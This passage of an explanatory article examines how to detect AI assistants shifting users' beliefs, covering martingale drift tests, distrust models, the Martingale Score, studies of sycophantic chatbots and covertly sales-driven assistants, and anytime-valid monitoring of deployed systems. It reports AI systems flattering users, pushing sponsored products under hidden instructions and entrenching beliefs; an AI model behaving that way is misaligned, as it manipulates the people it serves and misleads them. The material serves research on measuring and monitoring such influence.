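|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.240 | 0.180 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.141 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.071 | 0.054 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.023 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

A little suspicion greatly reduces the drift and lowers its limit by the same proportion, so a researcher who compared every group's drift with 0.18 would miss the misjudgement in all but the first row. If there are only two answers, she can work out the right limit from beliefs alone. Half-trusting customers must expect a "yes" 70% of the time, because their beliefs of 0.61 after a "yes" and 0.25 after a "no" average to 0.5 only at that rate. Bayes' rule then implies that they expect a "yes" for 85% of lasting products, and so a mean belief of at most 0.554.

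The answers also change how much these customers trust the assistant. A salesman rarely says "no", so a "no" raises their trust from 0.5 to 0.83, and their belief falls almost as far as it would with full trust. A "yes" lowers their trust to 0.36 and raises their belief less than half as much as it raises a trusting customer's.

Suspicion creates drift when the assistant is honest. If half the products last and the assistant is right 80% of the time, customers who half-trust it end with an average belief of 0.43 that a product will last, a drift of −0.071. Their suspicion is reasonable if half of all shops use honest assistants and half use biased ones, and their average drift across all the shops is zero. But a researcher who studied only one shop with an honest assistant could conclude that the assistant was disparaging the products.

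### The patterns that distrust allows

In Noor and Yang's model, any violation of the martingale property takes one of four forms if there are two possible answers and nobody responds to evidence in the wrong direction. The form depends on how the real source compares with the one people suspect.

| The real source, compared with the suspected one | Average movement of beliefs |
|---|---|
| Says "yes" more often to both true and false claims | Up, whatever the prior |
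| Says "yes" less often to both | Down, whatever the prior |
| Is right more often about both | High priors rise and low priors fall |
| Is right less often about both | High priors fall and low priors rise |

How much a user trusts a source affects only how far their belief moves. Noor and Yang illustrate the first row with an adviser who encourages nearly every student. A student who suspects the adviser is harsher than that isn't much surprised by criticism, so she lowers her opinion of her work less than she should.

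Mean drift can detect the patterns in the first two rows. The patterns in the other two rows cancel out in a group with as many doubters as believers, so the researcher can use a slope test for those.

The test can't show that distrust is the cause, though. Suppose the doubter with a prior of 0.2 uses an honest chatbot with 80% accuracy but thinks there is an even chance that it answers at random. Her average posterior is 0.182, the same as for the doubter in the earlier table of updating errors who trusted the chatbot but underreacted to evidence.

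A researcher could use the condition that Noor and Yang drop to tell these two apart. The researcher would tell some customers that the assistant gives a "durable" badge to 80% of products that last and 20% of those that don't, and tell others that the figures are 8% and 2%. The ratio is 4 to 1 in both cases, so someone who underreacts to the ratio, as the earlier doubter did, goes from 0.5 to 0.67 whichever badge she sees. A customer who thinks the badge may be awarded by coin toss goes to 0.65 after the common badge but only to 0.53 after the rare one. The comparison works only if customers trust both descriptions equally and suspect the same thing in both cases. A shop that claims to award very few badges might seem more honest, and Noor and Yang acknowledge that a stated source can affect trust in this way.

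Distrust can also affect how people read mixed evidence. If a half-trusting customer gets one "yes" and one "no" about the same product, her belief falls from 0.5 to 0.34, because the "no" shifts it more than the "yes" does. If she instead suspected the assistant of working for a competitor, and so of saying "no" 90% of the time, the same two answers would raise her belief to 0.66. Noor and Yang connect this to a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which people with opposite views on capital punishment read the same mixed evidence and moved further apart. In Noor and Yang's model, this happens only if people with different priors also have different suspicions.

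The result also depends on Noor and Yang's assumption that each answer has a separate chance of coming from the suspected source. This seems wrong for an assistant, because a customer who asks the same one twice will probably think it is honest both times or biased both times. If she does, the two answers together are equally likely in this example whether the product is good or bad, so her belief returns to 0.5.

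### Signals that are hard to interpret

A user can believe a source is honest without knowing how informative its answers are. In *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, Epstein and Halevy (2023) tested whether this uncertainty leads people to violate the martingale property.

Epstein and Halevy recruited 154 people at a laboratory in Toronto. Each person faced an urn of 10 balls, which was equally likely to hold 9 red and 1 black or 9 black and 1 red, and chose a colour to bet on for $20. To measure how likely people thought they were to win, the researchers offered them a series of choices between that bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning. The chance at which a person switched to the lottery is their probability equivalent for the bet.

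Participants then learned about a second urn, made by adding equal numbers of red and black balls to a copy of the first. They gave two new probability equivalents, one in case a ball drawn from the second urn was red and one in case it was black. In the control group, the experimenters added 5 balls of each colour. A draw in the bettor's colour should then raise her chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.66, and a draw in the other colour should lower it to 0.34. In the treatment group, the experimenters added either none or 45 of each colour, without saying how likely each option was. A favourable draw should raise the chance to 0.82 if they added none but only to 0.53 if they added 45.

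The two colours have symmetrical roles, so a Bayesian's two later answers should average to her first one. Epstein and Halevy allowed a margin of 2.5 percentage points. They excluded participants who switched back and forth in the list of choices or rated their chances higher after the unfavourable draw than after the favourable one, which left 129 for the analysis.

| Average of the two later answers | Known number of added balls (60 people) | Unknown number (69 people) |
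|---|---|---|
| Below the first answer | 20% | 32% |
| About equal to it | 50% | 32% |
| Above it | 30% | 36% |

The share who passed fell from 50% to 32%, which is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Most of the extra failures were in the "below" group. A cautious person could end up in that group by assuming the worst about each draw. She would treat a favourable draw as if it came from the urn with 90 extra balls, which gives a belief of 0.53, and an unfavourable draw as if it came from the urn with none, which gives 0.18. These average to about 0.36. A customer who can't tell whether an assistant is an expert or is guessing might similarly treat every "yes" as a guess and every "no" as expertise. Her average belief would then fall even if the assistant were honest.

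The test allows participants to hold any consistent view of how informative the draw was. After an unfavourable draw in the treatment group, 64 of the 69 people gave their bet a better chance than 0.324, which is correct if the two possible urns are equally likely. That result alone could mean only that they believed there were 90 extra balls, but a Bayesian with that belief would pass the test. She would move to 0.53 after a favourable draw and 0.47 after an unfavourable one, which average to 0.5.

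The shop's customers would also pass, because 0.8 and 0.2 average to 0.5. Their mean belief rises only because the assistant gives one answer far more often than they expect. So if a researcher makes both answers equally likely and asks users beforehand what they would believe after each one, any failure must come from something other than misjudged accuracy, such as the way users handle evidence or their dislike of uncertainty.

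The experiment also shows why such a test needs a control group. Half of the people who knew exactly how many balls there were also failed. Probability equivalents reflect people's attitudes to gambling as well as their beliefs, and 45% of participants valued even the original bet as if its chance of winning were below 47.5%. In the control group, 21 of the 30 people who valued that bet at about 50% passed, compared with 9 of the other 30. Epstein and Halevy therefore attribute only the difference between the groups to the unclear signal. The exclusions removed 12% of the control group and 20% of the treatment group, but this difference could be due to chance. The results are similar when all participants are included.

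### Evidence that people misjudge assistants

Users may overrate an assistant because assistants are often overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercial models across a range of tasks, finds that the models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, as people's does. The study did not measure users' confidence, so it shows a likely cause of misplaced trust but not the extent of it. Users who took a model's confidence at face value would be overconfident too, while those who remembered the standard warning that chatbots make mistakes might discount it by the right amount or by too much.

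Overrating a source's accuracy doesn't raise the drift above the honest limit unless the answers are also slanted. Suppose customers think an assistant is 90% accurate when it is 75% accurate, both for products that last and for products that don't. If half the products last, it says "yes" half the time, as customers expect, so there is no drift. If all of them last, the mean belief rises from 0.50 to 0.70, whereas it would rise to 0.82 if the assistant were 90% accurate. So when the researcher knows which claims are true, overrated accuracy without a slant shows up as a drift that is too small.

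In the earlier experiment, a card about a chatbot's persuasive purpose weakened the chatbot's effect. This suggests that people also don't fully allow for such a purpose without help, because the card would have made no difference if they had.

But this result doesn't show how far people fall short of a full discount. To measure that, researchers have to know the right discount. It is easy to calculate in the shop example because the assistant's answers don't depend on the facts, and a customer who understands this should ignore them. In a conversation about politics, a biased assistant may also supply useful facts, so a person who ignored it completely would discount too much.

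### Three explanations for the same drift

If a researcher finds a drift of 0.24 among the shop's customers and confirms that the assistant says "yes" to 90% of good products and 90% of bad ones, at least three explanations for the drift remain.

- The shop has told the assistant to sell, and customers don't know it.
- The assistant learned from enthusiastic reviews and recommends almost everything. Nobody intended this, and customers overrate its accuracy.
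- Customers know that its answers are worthless, but a friendly "yes" sways them anyway.

The answers are the same in all three cases, as are each customer's initial and final beliefs, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish the cases. The next table shows the results two further experiments would produce.

| Explanation | Drift after customers learn how the assistant answers | Drift after the shop removes its sales instructions |
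|---|---|---|
| Hidden agenda | Disappears | Disappears |
| Overrated accuracy, no agenda | Disappears | Stays at 0.24 |
| Faulty updating | Stays at 0.24 | Depends on why the assistant says "yes" |

The researcher can start with an easier measurement: asking customers before the conversation how often they expect a "yes" for a good product and for a bad one. If they say 80% and 20%, they have misjudged the assistant, and their beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2 follow from that mistake. If they say 90% and 90%, they have understood the assistant and should stay at 0.5, so the error is in how they update.

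To find an agenda, the researcher has to check whether the assistant's slant depends on sponsorship. With the shop's cooperation, she could randomly choose which products it sponsors and compare how often the assistant recommends the same product with and without sponsorship. A higher rate with sponsorship would point to a commercial agenda, because overall enthusiasm would raise both rates.

Without the shop's cooperation, a researcher may be able to weaken the agenda from the customer's side. *Just Ask for a Table* tested ways for ordinary users to avoid sponsored recommendations. The most effective one, asking for a table, cut the rate of these recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models. The researcher could give this request to a random half of customers and compare the drift in the two halves. But she should check that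 the request removes the slant without also making the answers more informative. A table of prices and warranties is better evidence than a simple "yes", and could change beliefs for that reason.

### Disclosing the agenda to a random half

By contrast, a notice about the agenda changes what customers believe about the assistant, but not the assistant itself. The researcher randomly chooses which customers see the notice and compares the two groups' average beliefs, so she can measure the notice's effect without knowing which products last.

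The clearest result comes from a notice that gives the actual numbers: "This assistant says 'yes' to 90% of products, whether or not they last." A Bayesian who believes this should stay at 0.5, so any remaining drift is a sign of faulty updating. The researcher can check that customers read and believed the notice by asking them afterwards how often the assistant says "yes" to a bad product.

Most real notices are vaguer. If customers learn only that the shop earns a commission, they have to guess how much this affects the answers, and some trust is reasonable. A remaining drift of 0.07 could come from customers who all only half trust the assistant, or from a group in which 30% missed the notice and drifted by 0.24 while the other 70% ignored the assistant. The average drift is nearly the same in both groups, but individual beliefs differ. After hearing "yes", customers in the first group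 are at about 0.61, while those in the second are at 0.8 if they missed the notice and 0.5 if they ignored the assistant.

The researcher should also give the same notice to customers of an honest assistant. Otherwise, she can't tell whether the notice helps people judge the source or just makes them doubt everything. The table assumes that half the products last and that a vague notice reduces trust from 1 to 0.5.

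| Assistant | Drift without the notice | Drift with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" 90% of the time whatever the facts | +0.24 | +0.07 |
| Honest, 80% accurate | 0 | −0.07 |

The notice lowers the average belief in both rows. If the researcher had studied only the honest assistant, she could have taken the fall of 0.07 as a sign that customers had recognized a hidden agenda. A drop after disclosure shows that the notice reduced trust, but she still has to examine the answers to find out whether they deserved to be trusted.

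In open conversation, a notice may also change what the assistant says. Customers may argue back more, as participants did after reading the card about persuasive purpose, and the assistant may respond with better evidence or press harder. The researcher could keep the answers the same in both groups by showing everyone recorded ones, but the study would then be less like a real conversation. People who were warned may also understate how much their beliefs changed, to avoid seeming gullible. It therefore helps to measure a choice that costs them something, such as whether they buy the product with their own money.

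In one condition of the e-book experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the researchers warned readers that the chatbot would promote some products and also put a "Sponsored" label next to each promoted book. The two should affect beliefs differently, because a general warning gives readers a reason to doubt every recommendation, including the honest ones, while a label shows them which recommendations to doubt. Researchers would need to test the warning and the labels separately to learn whether people can correctly adjust for a source's interest, and not just whether they become more cautious.

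## A chatbot that agrees with everyone: shifts that cancel in the average

The shop's assistant pushed all of its customers in the same direction. A sycophantic chatbot, meaning one that tends to agree with whatever opinion a user expresses, pushes different people in different directions. Suppose half the tenants in a study start at 0.8 that their landlord may keep the deposit and the other half start at 0.2. The chatbot tells each of them that she is probably right. The believers go from 0.8 to 0.9 and the doubters from 0.2 to 0.1, so

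mean drift = ½ × 0.1 + ½ × (−0.1) = 0

Everyone's belief has become more extreme, but the average is still 0.5. The effects of the two sides in the conspiracy experiments cancelled in a similar way, but the researchers had assigned the sides and could separate them. Here the chatbot agrees with each user, so the researcher has to sort the changes by what each user believed beforehand.

### The slope test

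The simplest way to do this is to fit a straight line to the data:

change in belief = intercept + slope × prior + error

Under the martingale property, the average change is zero at every prior, so the slope should be zero. In the example, the believers' priors are 0.6 higher than the doubters' and their changes are 0.2 higher, so the slope is 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. A positive slope means people move further towards the side they already favoured, while a negative slope means they move towards each other.

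Excess movement also detects the pattern. By the earlier formula, it is 0.1 × (1 − 1.6) = −0.06 for a believer and −0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = −0.06 for a doubter. But the slope is easier to interpret when a chatbot both flatters people and sells something. If the chatbot raised every tenant's belief by a further 0.05, the slope would still be one third and only the intercept would rise. Excess movement mixes the two effects unless the mean prior is 0.5.

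A straight line fitted to the changes in belief can still miss a curved pattern. Suppose equal numbers of users start at 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. If those at 0.6 rise by 0.1, those at 0.4 fall by 0.1, those at 0.9 fall by 0.025 and those at 0.1 rise by 0.025, the slope is zero. The researcher should therefore also look at the average change at each level of prior belief.

### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use this slope to measure whether language models cling to their first opinion as they reason. For a set of priors b and changes Δb, the score is the ordinary least-squares slope:

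M = Σ (Δbᵢ − mean Δb) × (bᵢ − mean b) / Σ (bᵢ − mean b)²

They call a positive score belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, a line of reasoning that starts at 0.8 moves up by 0.06 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.2.

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models forecast events from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, judged opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and used a paper's abstract and reviews to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted it. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. A separate judge model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step.

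With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and question type. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. These figures are per step, so the effect can build up over a long chain of reasoning. Telling the models to consider that they might be wrong barely lowered the reported average, from 0.075 with no instruction to 0.072. Debate reduced entrenchment overall. Most of its forecasting scores were slightly negative, though none differed significantly from zero.

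For the forecasts, probabilities were less accurate in settings where the score was further from zero. Because the score is calculated without knowing the outcomes, this link is the best evidence that it measures a real fault in reasoning. He et al. did not find the same link for paper decisions, and they attribute this to noise in conference reviewing.

They also call the martingale property the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality, citing Molavi. His theorem supports this only for people with correct expectations about their signals. Without that condition, a Bayesian can have almost any slope.

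### Applying the score to people

He and colleagues suggest using the score to study sycophancy and people's interactions with AI. Their judge reads a model's reasoning and reports its own view of the question, as an independent observer. To study users, a researcher would first have to replace the judge's view with the probabilities that the users themselves give.

In April 2025, He and colleagues tested the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI soon withdrew for being too sycophantic. On the Reddit opinions, with no special instructions, it scored 0.070, and the May version scored 0.067. The prompts differed somewhat, so the comparison is rough. But there was little reason to expect a large difference, because the score measures how a model treats its own first opinion, whereas a sycophantic model defers to the user's.

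The second change concerns the evidence. A model reasoning alone receives nothing new, while a user who asks a chatbot a question does. If everyone asks the same question, honest answers give a negative slope. Suppose the law does cap deposits, and a chatbot that users know to be 80% accurate answers each of them separately. Users who start at 0.2 rise by 0.212 on average and those who start at 0.8 rise by 0.053, so

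slope = (0.053 − 0.212) / 0.6 ≈ −0.26

If there is no cap, the doubters' average belief falls by 0.053 and the believers' by 0.212, and the slope is the same. Honest evidence moves people's beliefs closer together, whichever of them is right. In a study with one question, a slope of zero could therefore mean that the chatbot had flattered its users just enough to cancel the effect of honest evidence.

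Asking about many claims solves this problem if users are calibrated, because an honest chatbot then produces a slope of zero. But people are often overconfident. If only 60% of the claims they give a probability of 0.8 are true, and 40% of the claims they give 0.2 are true, the same honest chatbot produces a slope of about −0.18. A researcher who knows which claims are true can remove this effect with the weights described earlier, which make the share of true claims at each level of prior belief equal to that level.

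She also has to word the claims without looking at who believes what. If she reworded each claim so that "up" always meant toward the user's own side, the tenants in the opening example would all start at 0.8 and rise to 0.9. Their priors would not vary, so she could not estimate a slope, but the mean drift would be 0.1. Testing whether the mean drift is zero is also legitimate, and simpler, as long as every user has a side.

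### Sycophants and ideal Bayesians

A user doesn't have to reason badly for a sycophant to lead her astray. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate a user who starts at 0.5 about a claim H that is in fact true. Each round of their model has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, choosing H with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
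2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence. Each one favours H with probability 0.6 if H is true and 0.4 if it is false.
3. With probability π, the chatbot claims whatever best supports the opinion she voiced, true or not. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two pieces at random.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, believing that the chatbot always reports truthfully and at random.

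Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure that H was false. With an impartial chatbot this almost never happened. The rate was significantly higher even at π = 0.1, and it reached one half at π = 1, when the replies no longer depend on the truth. They cite an estimate that leading models reply sycophantically 50% to 70% of the time.

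In the drift identity, the error is the gap between how often the user expects the reply to favour H and how often it does. A user at 0.8 expects this 56% of the time. A chatbot with π = 1 favours H whenever she does, which is 80% of the time, so her belief rises to 0.831 on average after one round. The belief of a user at 0.2 falls by the same amount on average. The slope over that round is about 0.10.

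But detection depends on when the researcher measures beliefs. All of the simulated users start at 0.5, and with π = 1 half of them end up close to 0 and half close to 1. The mean drift is zero. Excess movement is also zero, because movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.25. All users have the same prior, so there is no slope to estimate. From the first and last beliefs alone, these users look just like people who have learned the answers to a balanced set of questions. Also measuring beliefs after the first round would reveal the problem. Half the users are then at 0.6, and about 74% of them become sure of H, whereas a correctly informed Bayesian at 0.6 should do so 60% of the time.

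Forcing the chatbot to report only true evidence makes these spirals rarer but doesn't eliminate them. When the user voices the false opinion, the chatbot can find a true piece of evidence for it 64% of the time, while an impartial source would give her such evidence 40% of the time. The rate of false certainty is still significantly raised at π = 0.1.

Chandra and colleagues then give the user a correct account of how the chatbot works, except that she doesn't know π and considers every value equally likely. Spirals become much rarer, but for π between 0.1 and 0.5 they are still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. From 0.6 upwards the rate declines, because she quickly notices the flattery and discounts it. If the chatbot must also stick to true evidence, the rate exceeds that of an impartial chatbot from π = 0.2 upwards. They suspect that selected facts are harder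 to recognize as flattery than invented ones.

This informed user has limited vulnerability to sycophancy. Her expectations are correct when averaged over the values of π that she considers possible, so when she reaches 99% confidence she is right at least 99% of the time. If H is true, she can therefore become that sure of the opposite at most 1 time in 99. Sycophancy can raise her risk for particular values of π, but the average over all of them stays at or below about 1%. As Chandra and colleagues point out, that could still be a lot of people when a chatbot has a billion users. The large effects in their model, however, come from users who don't know that the chatbot may be sycophantic.

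### A sycophant that passes every test

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a subtler kind of agreement. As before, the user voices each hypothesis with probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot then produces examples as if that hypothesis were true, instead of always producing the one that supports it most. She mistakes the examples for independent data about the world.

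They prove that the average belief in a population of such users never moves from the prior, even though each user becomes more and more certain of either H or its opposite. The user at 0.8 voices H 80% of the time and then gets an example supporting H with probability 0.6. She voices the opposite 20% of the time and then gets an example supporting H with probability 0.4. Overall, she sees examples supporting H 56% of the time, exactly the rate she expects. The rates match at every prior, so the shifts cancel at each prior as well as across the population, and mean drift, the slope and excess movement all average zero. None of these tests can detect that the chatbot tells users nothing about the world.

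The user's own message does reveal the chatbot's tendency to agree. Under the martingale property, a person can't use anything she already knows, including what she typed, to predict how her belief will change. Suppose tenants start at 0.5 and treat the chatbot's examples as 80% reliable. Tenants who say that the landlord is in the right will end at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, and those who say he is in the wrong will end at 0.32. A researcher who compares the two groups will see a gap of 0.36 between people who reported the same prior.

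The researcher can't attribute the whole gap to the chatbot, however. A tenant who answered 0.5 on a slider but leans slightly towards the landlord is more likely both to say so in her message and to give a higher number at the end. To allow for this, the researcher needs a control group whose members state a leaning but don't discuss it with the chatbot.

### What happens to real users

Batista and Griffiths tested their account with a version of a 1960 puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and had them try to work it out over three rounds with GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each round, participants stated their guess and how likely they thought it was to be right. The table shows four of the five groups.

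| What the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Its own choice, with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot did about as badly as one told to confirm every guess. The discovery rates are good evidence that it wasn't giving people the examples they needed. The confidence figures are harder to use as a martingale test, because participants could change their guess between rounds. A Bayesian can expect her probability for whichever hypothesis looks best at the time to rise, even though she can't expect this for any fixed hypothesis. The 5.4-point gain in confidence is therefore compatible with perfect updating.

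Evidence on political attitudes is mixed. The preprint *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. People stated their attitudes and certainty before being randomly assigned to a chatbot, so the design supplies the priors that a slope test needs. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their certainty. But according to a summary in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), standard models had no effect on attitudes, and explicitly sycophantic ones shifted them only sometimes.

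Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment includes the control group that the earlier studies often lacked. Each of 1,510 Americans made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in a fund or how much money to share with a stranger. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after chatting for a few minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Some chatbots had ordinary instructions, and others had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning.

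The ordinary chatbots were sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations they raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, a chat with one brought the average choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, from a gap of 1.03 in the control group. The more sycophantic chatbots raised supporting considerations 77% of the time and left the gap almost unchanged. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the ordinary chatbots would widen the gap.

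The deposit-cap calculation suggests an interpretation. People facing the same decision should converge when they receive useful information, and the ordinary chatbots did reduce errors on tasks with a correct answer. With the more sycophantic chatbots, the extra flattery cancelled most of that convergence. A researcher who tested only those chatbots and found no change in the gap might have concluded that they had no influence.

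These were choices, though, not probabilities. Conlon and Schwardmann's closest measure of belief was people's confidence that the right decision was on the side they had leaned towards, and the ordinary chatbots made no significant difference to it. A few minutes on an investment question is also a weak test of what might happen over 100 rounds about someone's private theory.

### Noise in the first answer

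Careless answers raise excess movement, as the forecasting data showed, and also lower the slope. If a tenant who believes 0.8 first reports 0.9 and then answers accurately, her recorded prior is 0.1 too high and her recorded change is 0.1 too low.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, work out the size of this bias. If V is the variance of people's real priors and σ² is the variance of the error in the first answer, then in a large sample

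measured slope = (true slope × V − σ²) / (V + σ²)

The table applies this to the tenants at 0.2 and 0.8, for whom V is 0.09.

| Standard deviation of the error | Slope if no belief changes | Slope with the agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.17 | −0.24 | 0.01 |
| 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.08 |

With an error of 17 points, the chatbot's effect almost disappears from both the slope and excess movement. The noise adds 2σ², or about 0.06, to each tenant's excess movement of −0.06. A smaller error is enough to hide the effect if people's priors are closer together. When the real priors have a standard deviation of 0.15, half that of the tenants' priors, an error of 10 points turns the agreeable chatbot's slope negative.

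He and colleagues don't mention this bias. Because the bias is negative, independent errors can't explain their positive scores and have probably made those scores too small. Akke and colleagues applied a corrected version of the test to five newer models choosing experiments in chemistry and biology, and still found negative slopes. These models overreacted to each new batch of results. The two findings don't conflict, because the models in the earlier study were reasoning without any new data.

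A control group is the most familiar remedy. If its members state their beliefs before and after a neutral conversation, their slope reflects only the bias. With an error of 10 points, the researcher would measure a slope of −0.10 in the control group and 0.20 in the chatbot group. The difference of 0.30 has the right sign but is slightly below the true value of one third, because noise in the priors also flattens the line.

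She can also ask for the prior more than once. Averaging two answers with independent errors halves σ². Akke and colleagues do better by using an earlier reading as an instrument, which means a stand-in for the prior whose error is unrelated to the errors in the change. For a user who answers twice before the conversation and once after it,

corrected slope = Cov(final − second answer, first answer) / Cov(second answer, first answer)

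The error in the second answer still affects the change, but it is unrelated to the first answer, so it drops out of the average. For the tenants this gives 0.03 / 0.09, the correct one third. Akke and colleagues checked the method on a simulated Bayesian with noisy readings. The ordinary slope was −0.035, which would have made the Bayesian look irrational. The corrected slope was 0.002, and its confidence interval included zero.

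The correction fails if users remember their first answer and repeat it with the same error. The researcher should therefore ask the two questions on different days, or word them differently and put other questions in between. An error that a user makes in all three answers does less harm, because it cancels out when the researcher calculates the change.

The same precaution applies if she skips the regression and compares believers with doubters. Some of the people who report 0.9 will have overstated their belief, and they will appear to become more moderate whatever the chatbot says. She should use the first answer to sort people into groups and measure the change from the second answer.

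## Monitoring a deployed assistant with a test that can be checked at any time

All the tests so far use a finished set of conversations. A deployed assistant keeps having new ones, and the people responsible for it will want to check the results daily and act as soon as users' beliefs start to drift. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this, because every extra check adds to the risk of a false alarm.

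### Why repeated checks mislead

A test at the 5% level wrongly detects a drift 5% of the time if the researcher runs it once, at a sample size she chose beforehand. If she also runs it halfway through, the rate rises to about 8%, and with ten evenly spaced checks it is about 19%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who checks continuously is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. When there is no drift, the sum of n belief changes typically moves away from zero in proportion to √n. The cutoff for significance grows at the same rate, so random variation eventually carries the sum past it.

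Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, simulated 1,000 survey experiments in which nothing had any effect. They ran a standard test after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, and got at least one false positive in about 35% of the experiments. A test designed for continuous checking gave false positives in fewer than 5% of them.

Checking early is common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted looking at whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. Companies that compare two versions of a web page on live visitors have the same problem. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) presents a remedy for them, and *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise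 A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial Adobe service that allows continuous checking.

### Betting against zero drift

The remedy treats the test as a series of bets with imaginary money. The researcher starts with a wealth of 1. Before each conversation she chooses a stake between 0 and 1, using only what she has seen so far. Afterwards she updates her wealth:

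new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × belief change)

With a stake of 0.25, the wealth grows by 5% when a user's belief rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and shrinks by 5% when it falls from 0.5 to 0.3. No belief can fall by more than 1, so the wealth never becomes negative. The researcher raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 20.

The hypothesis she bets against is that the average belief change, given everything recorded so far, is zero. If it is true, then

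expected new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × 0) = old wealth

so her wealth is a martingale. Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often such a wealth can reach 20. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose she stops betting if her wealth reaches 20, and otherwise continues until conversation N.
2. Every bet she makes is fair, and her wealth stays constant once she stops, so her average final wealth is still 1.
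3. Her final wealth is at least 20 if there was an alarm and at least 0 if there wasn't. Therefore 1 ≥ 20 × P(alarm by conversation N).
4. The probability of an alarm is thus at most 1/20, or 5%. This holds for every N, so it holds however long she continues and however often she looks.

The third step is the same argument that capped the prosecutor's convictions at 60%. Ramdas and colleagues define an e-process as a non-negative running measure of evidence whose expected value, under the hypothesis being tested, is at most 1 no matter when one stops. The researcher's wealth is a simple example.

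A user's belief is a martingale under the user's own subjective distribution, but the researcher's wealth, which accumulates across many users, is a martingale only if their belief changes average zero under the true distribution. Molavi's tenants were perfectly Bayesian, yet the beliefs of a quarter of them rose by 0.3 and those of the rest by 0.5. If the researcher staked 0.25, these changes would trigger an alarm after about 30 conversations.

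*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) develops this test for any quantity with known limits. The observations don't have to be independent or equally variable, as long as each has the same expected value given the ones before it. The paper also proves that every test martingale for such a hypothesis takes this form, with some rule for choosing the stakes.

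### How many conversations an alarm takes

Wealth grows by multiplication, so its logarithm grows by addition. For small y, ln(1 + y) is approximately y − y²/2. If the belief changes have a standard deviation σ that is much larger than the drift, then

growth per conversation ≈ stake × drift − stake² × σ² / 2

best fixed stake ≈ drift / σ²

conversations needed ≈ 2 × σ² × ln(20) / drift²

The third line divides ln(20), about 3.0, by the growth at the best stake. With σ = 0.2, it comes to 0.24 / drift².

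| Drift | Best stake | Conversations, upward drift only | Conversations, drift in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 600 | 740 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 2,400 | 2,950 |
| 0.001 | 0.025 | 240,000 | 295,000 |

To watch for drift in both directions, the researcher bets half her money on a rise and half on a fall. The winning half alone must multiply by 40 to reach 20 times her starting total, and ln(40) is 23% larger than ln(20).

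The approximation is close. If beliefs rise by 0.2 for 55% of users and fall by 0.2 for the other 45%, the drift is 0.02 and the exact growth rate gives 598 conversations. A better test wouldn't need many fewer. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves a lower bound on the average sample that any test with this guarantee needs, and for normally distributed changes the bound is the same formula.

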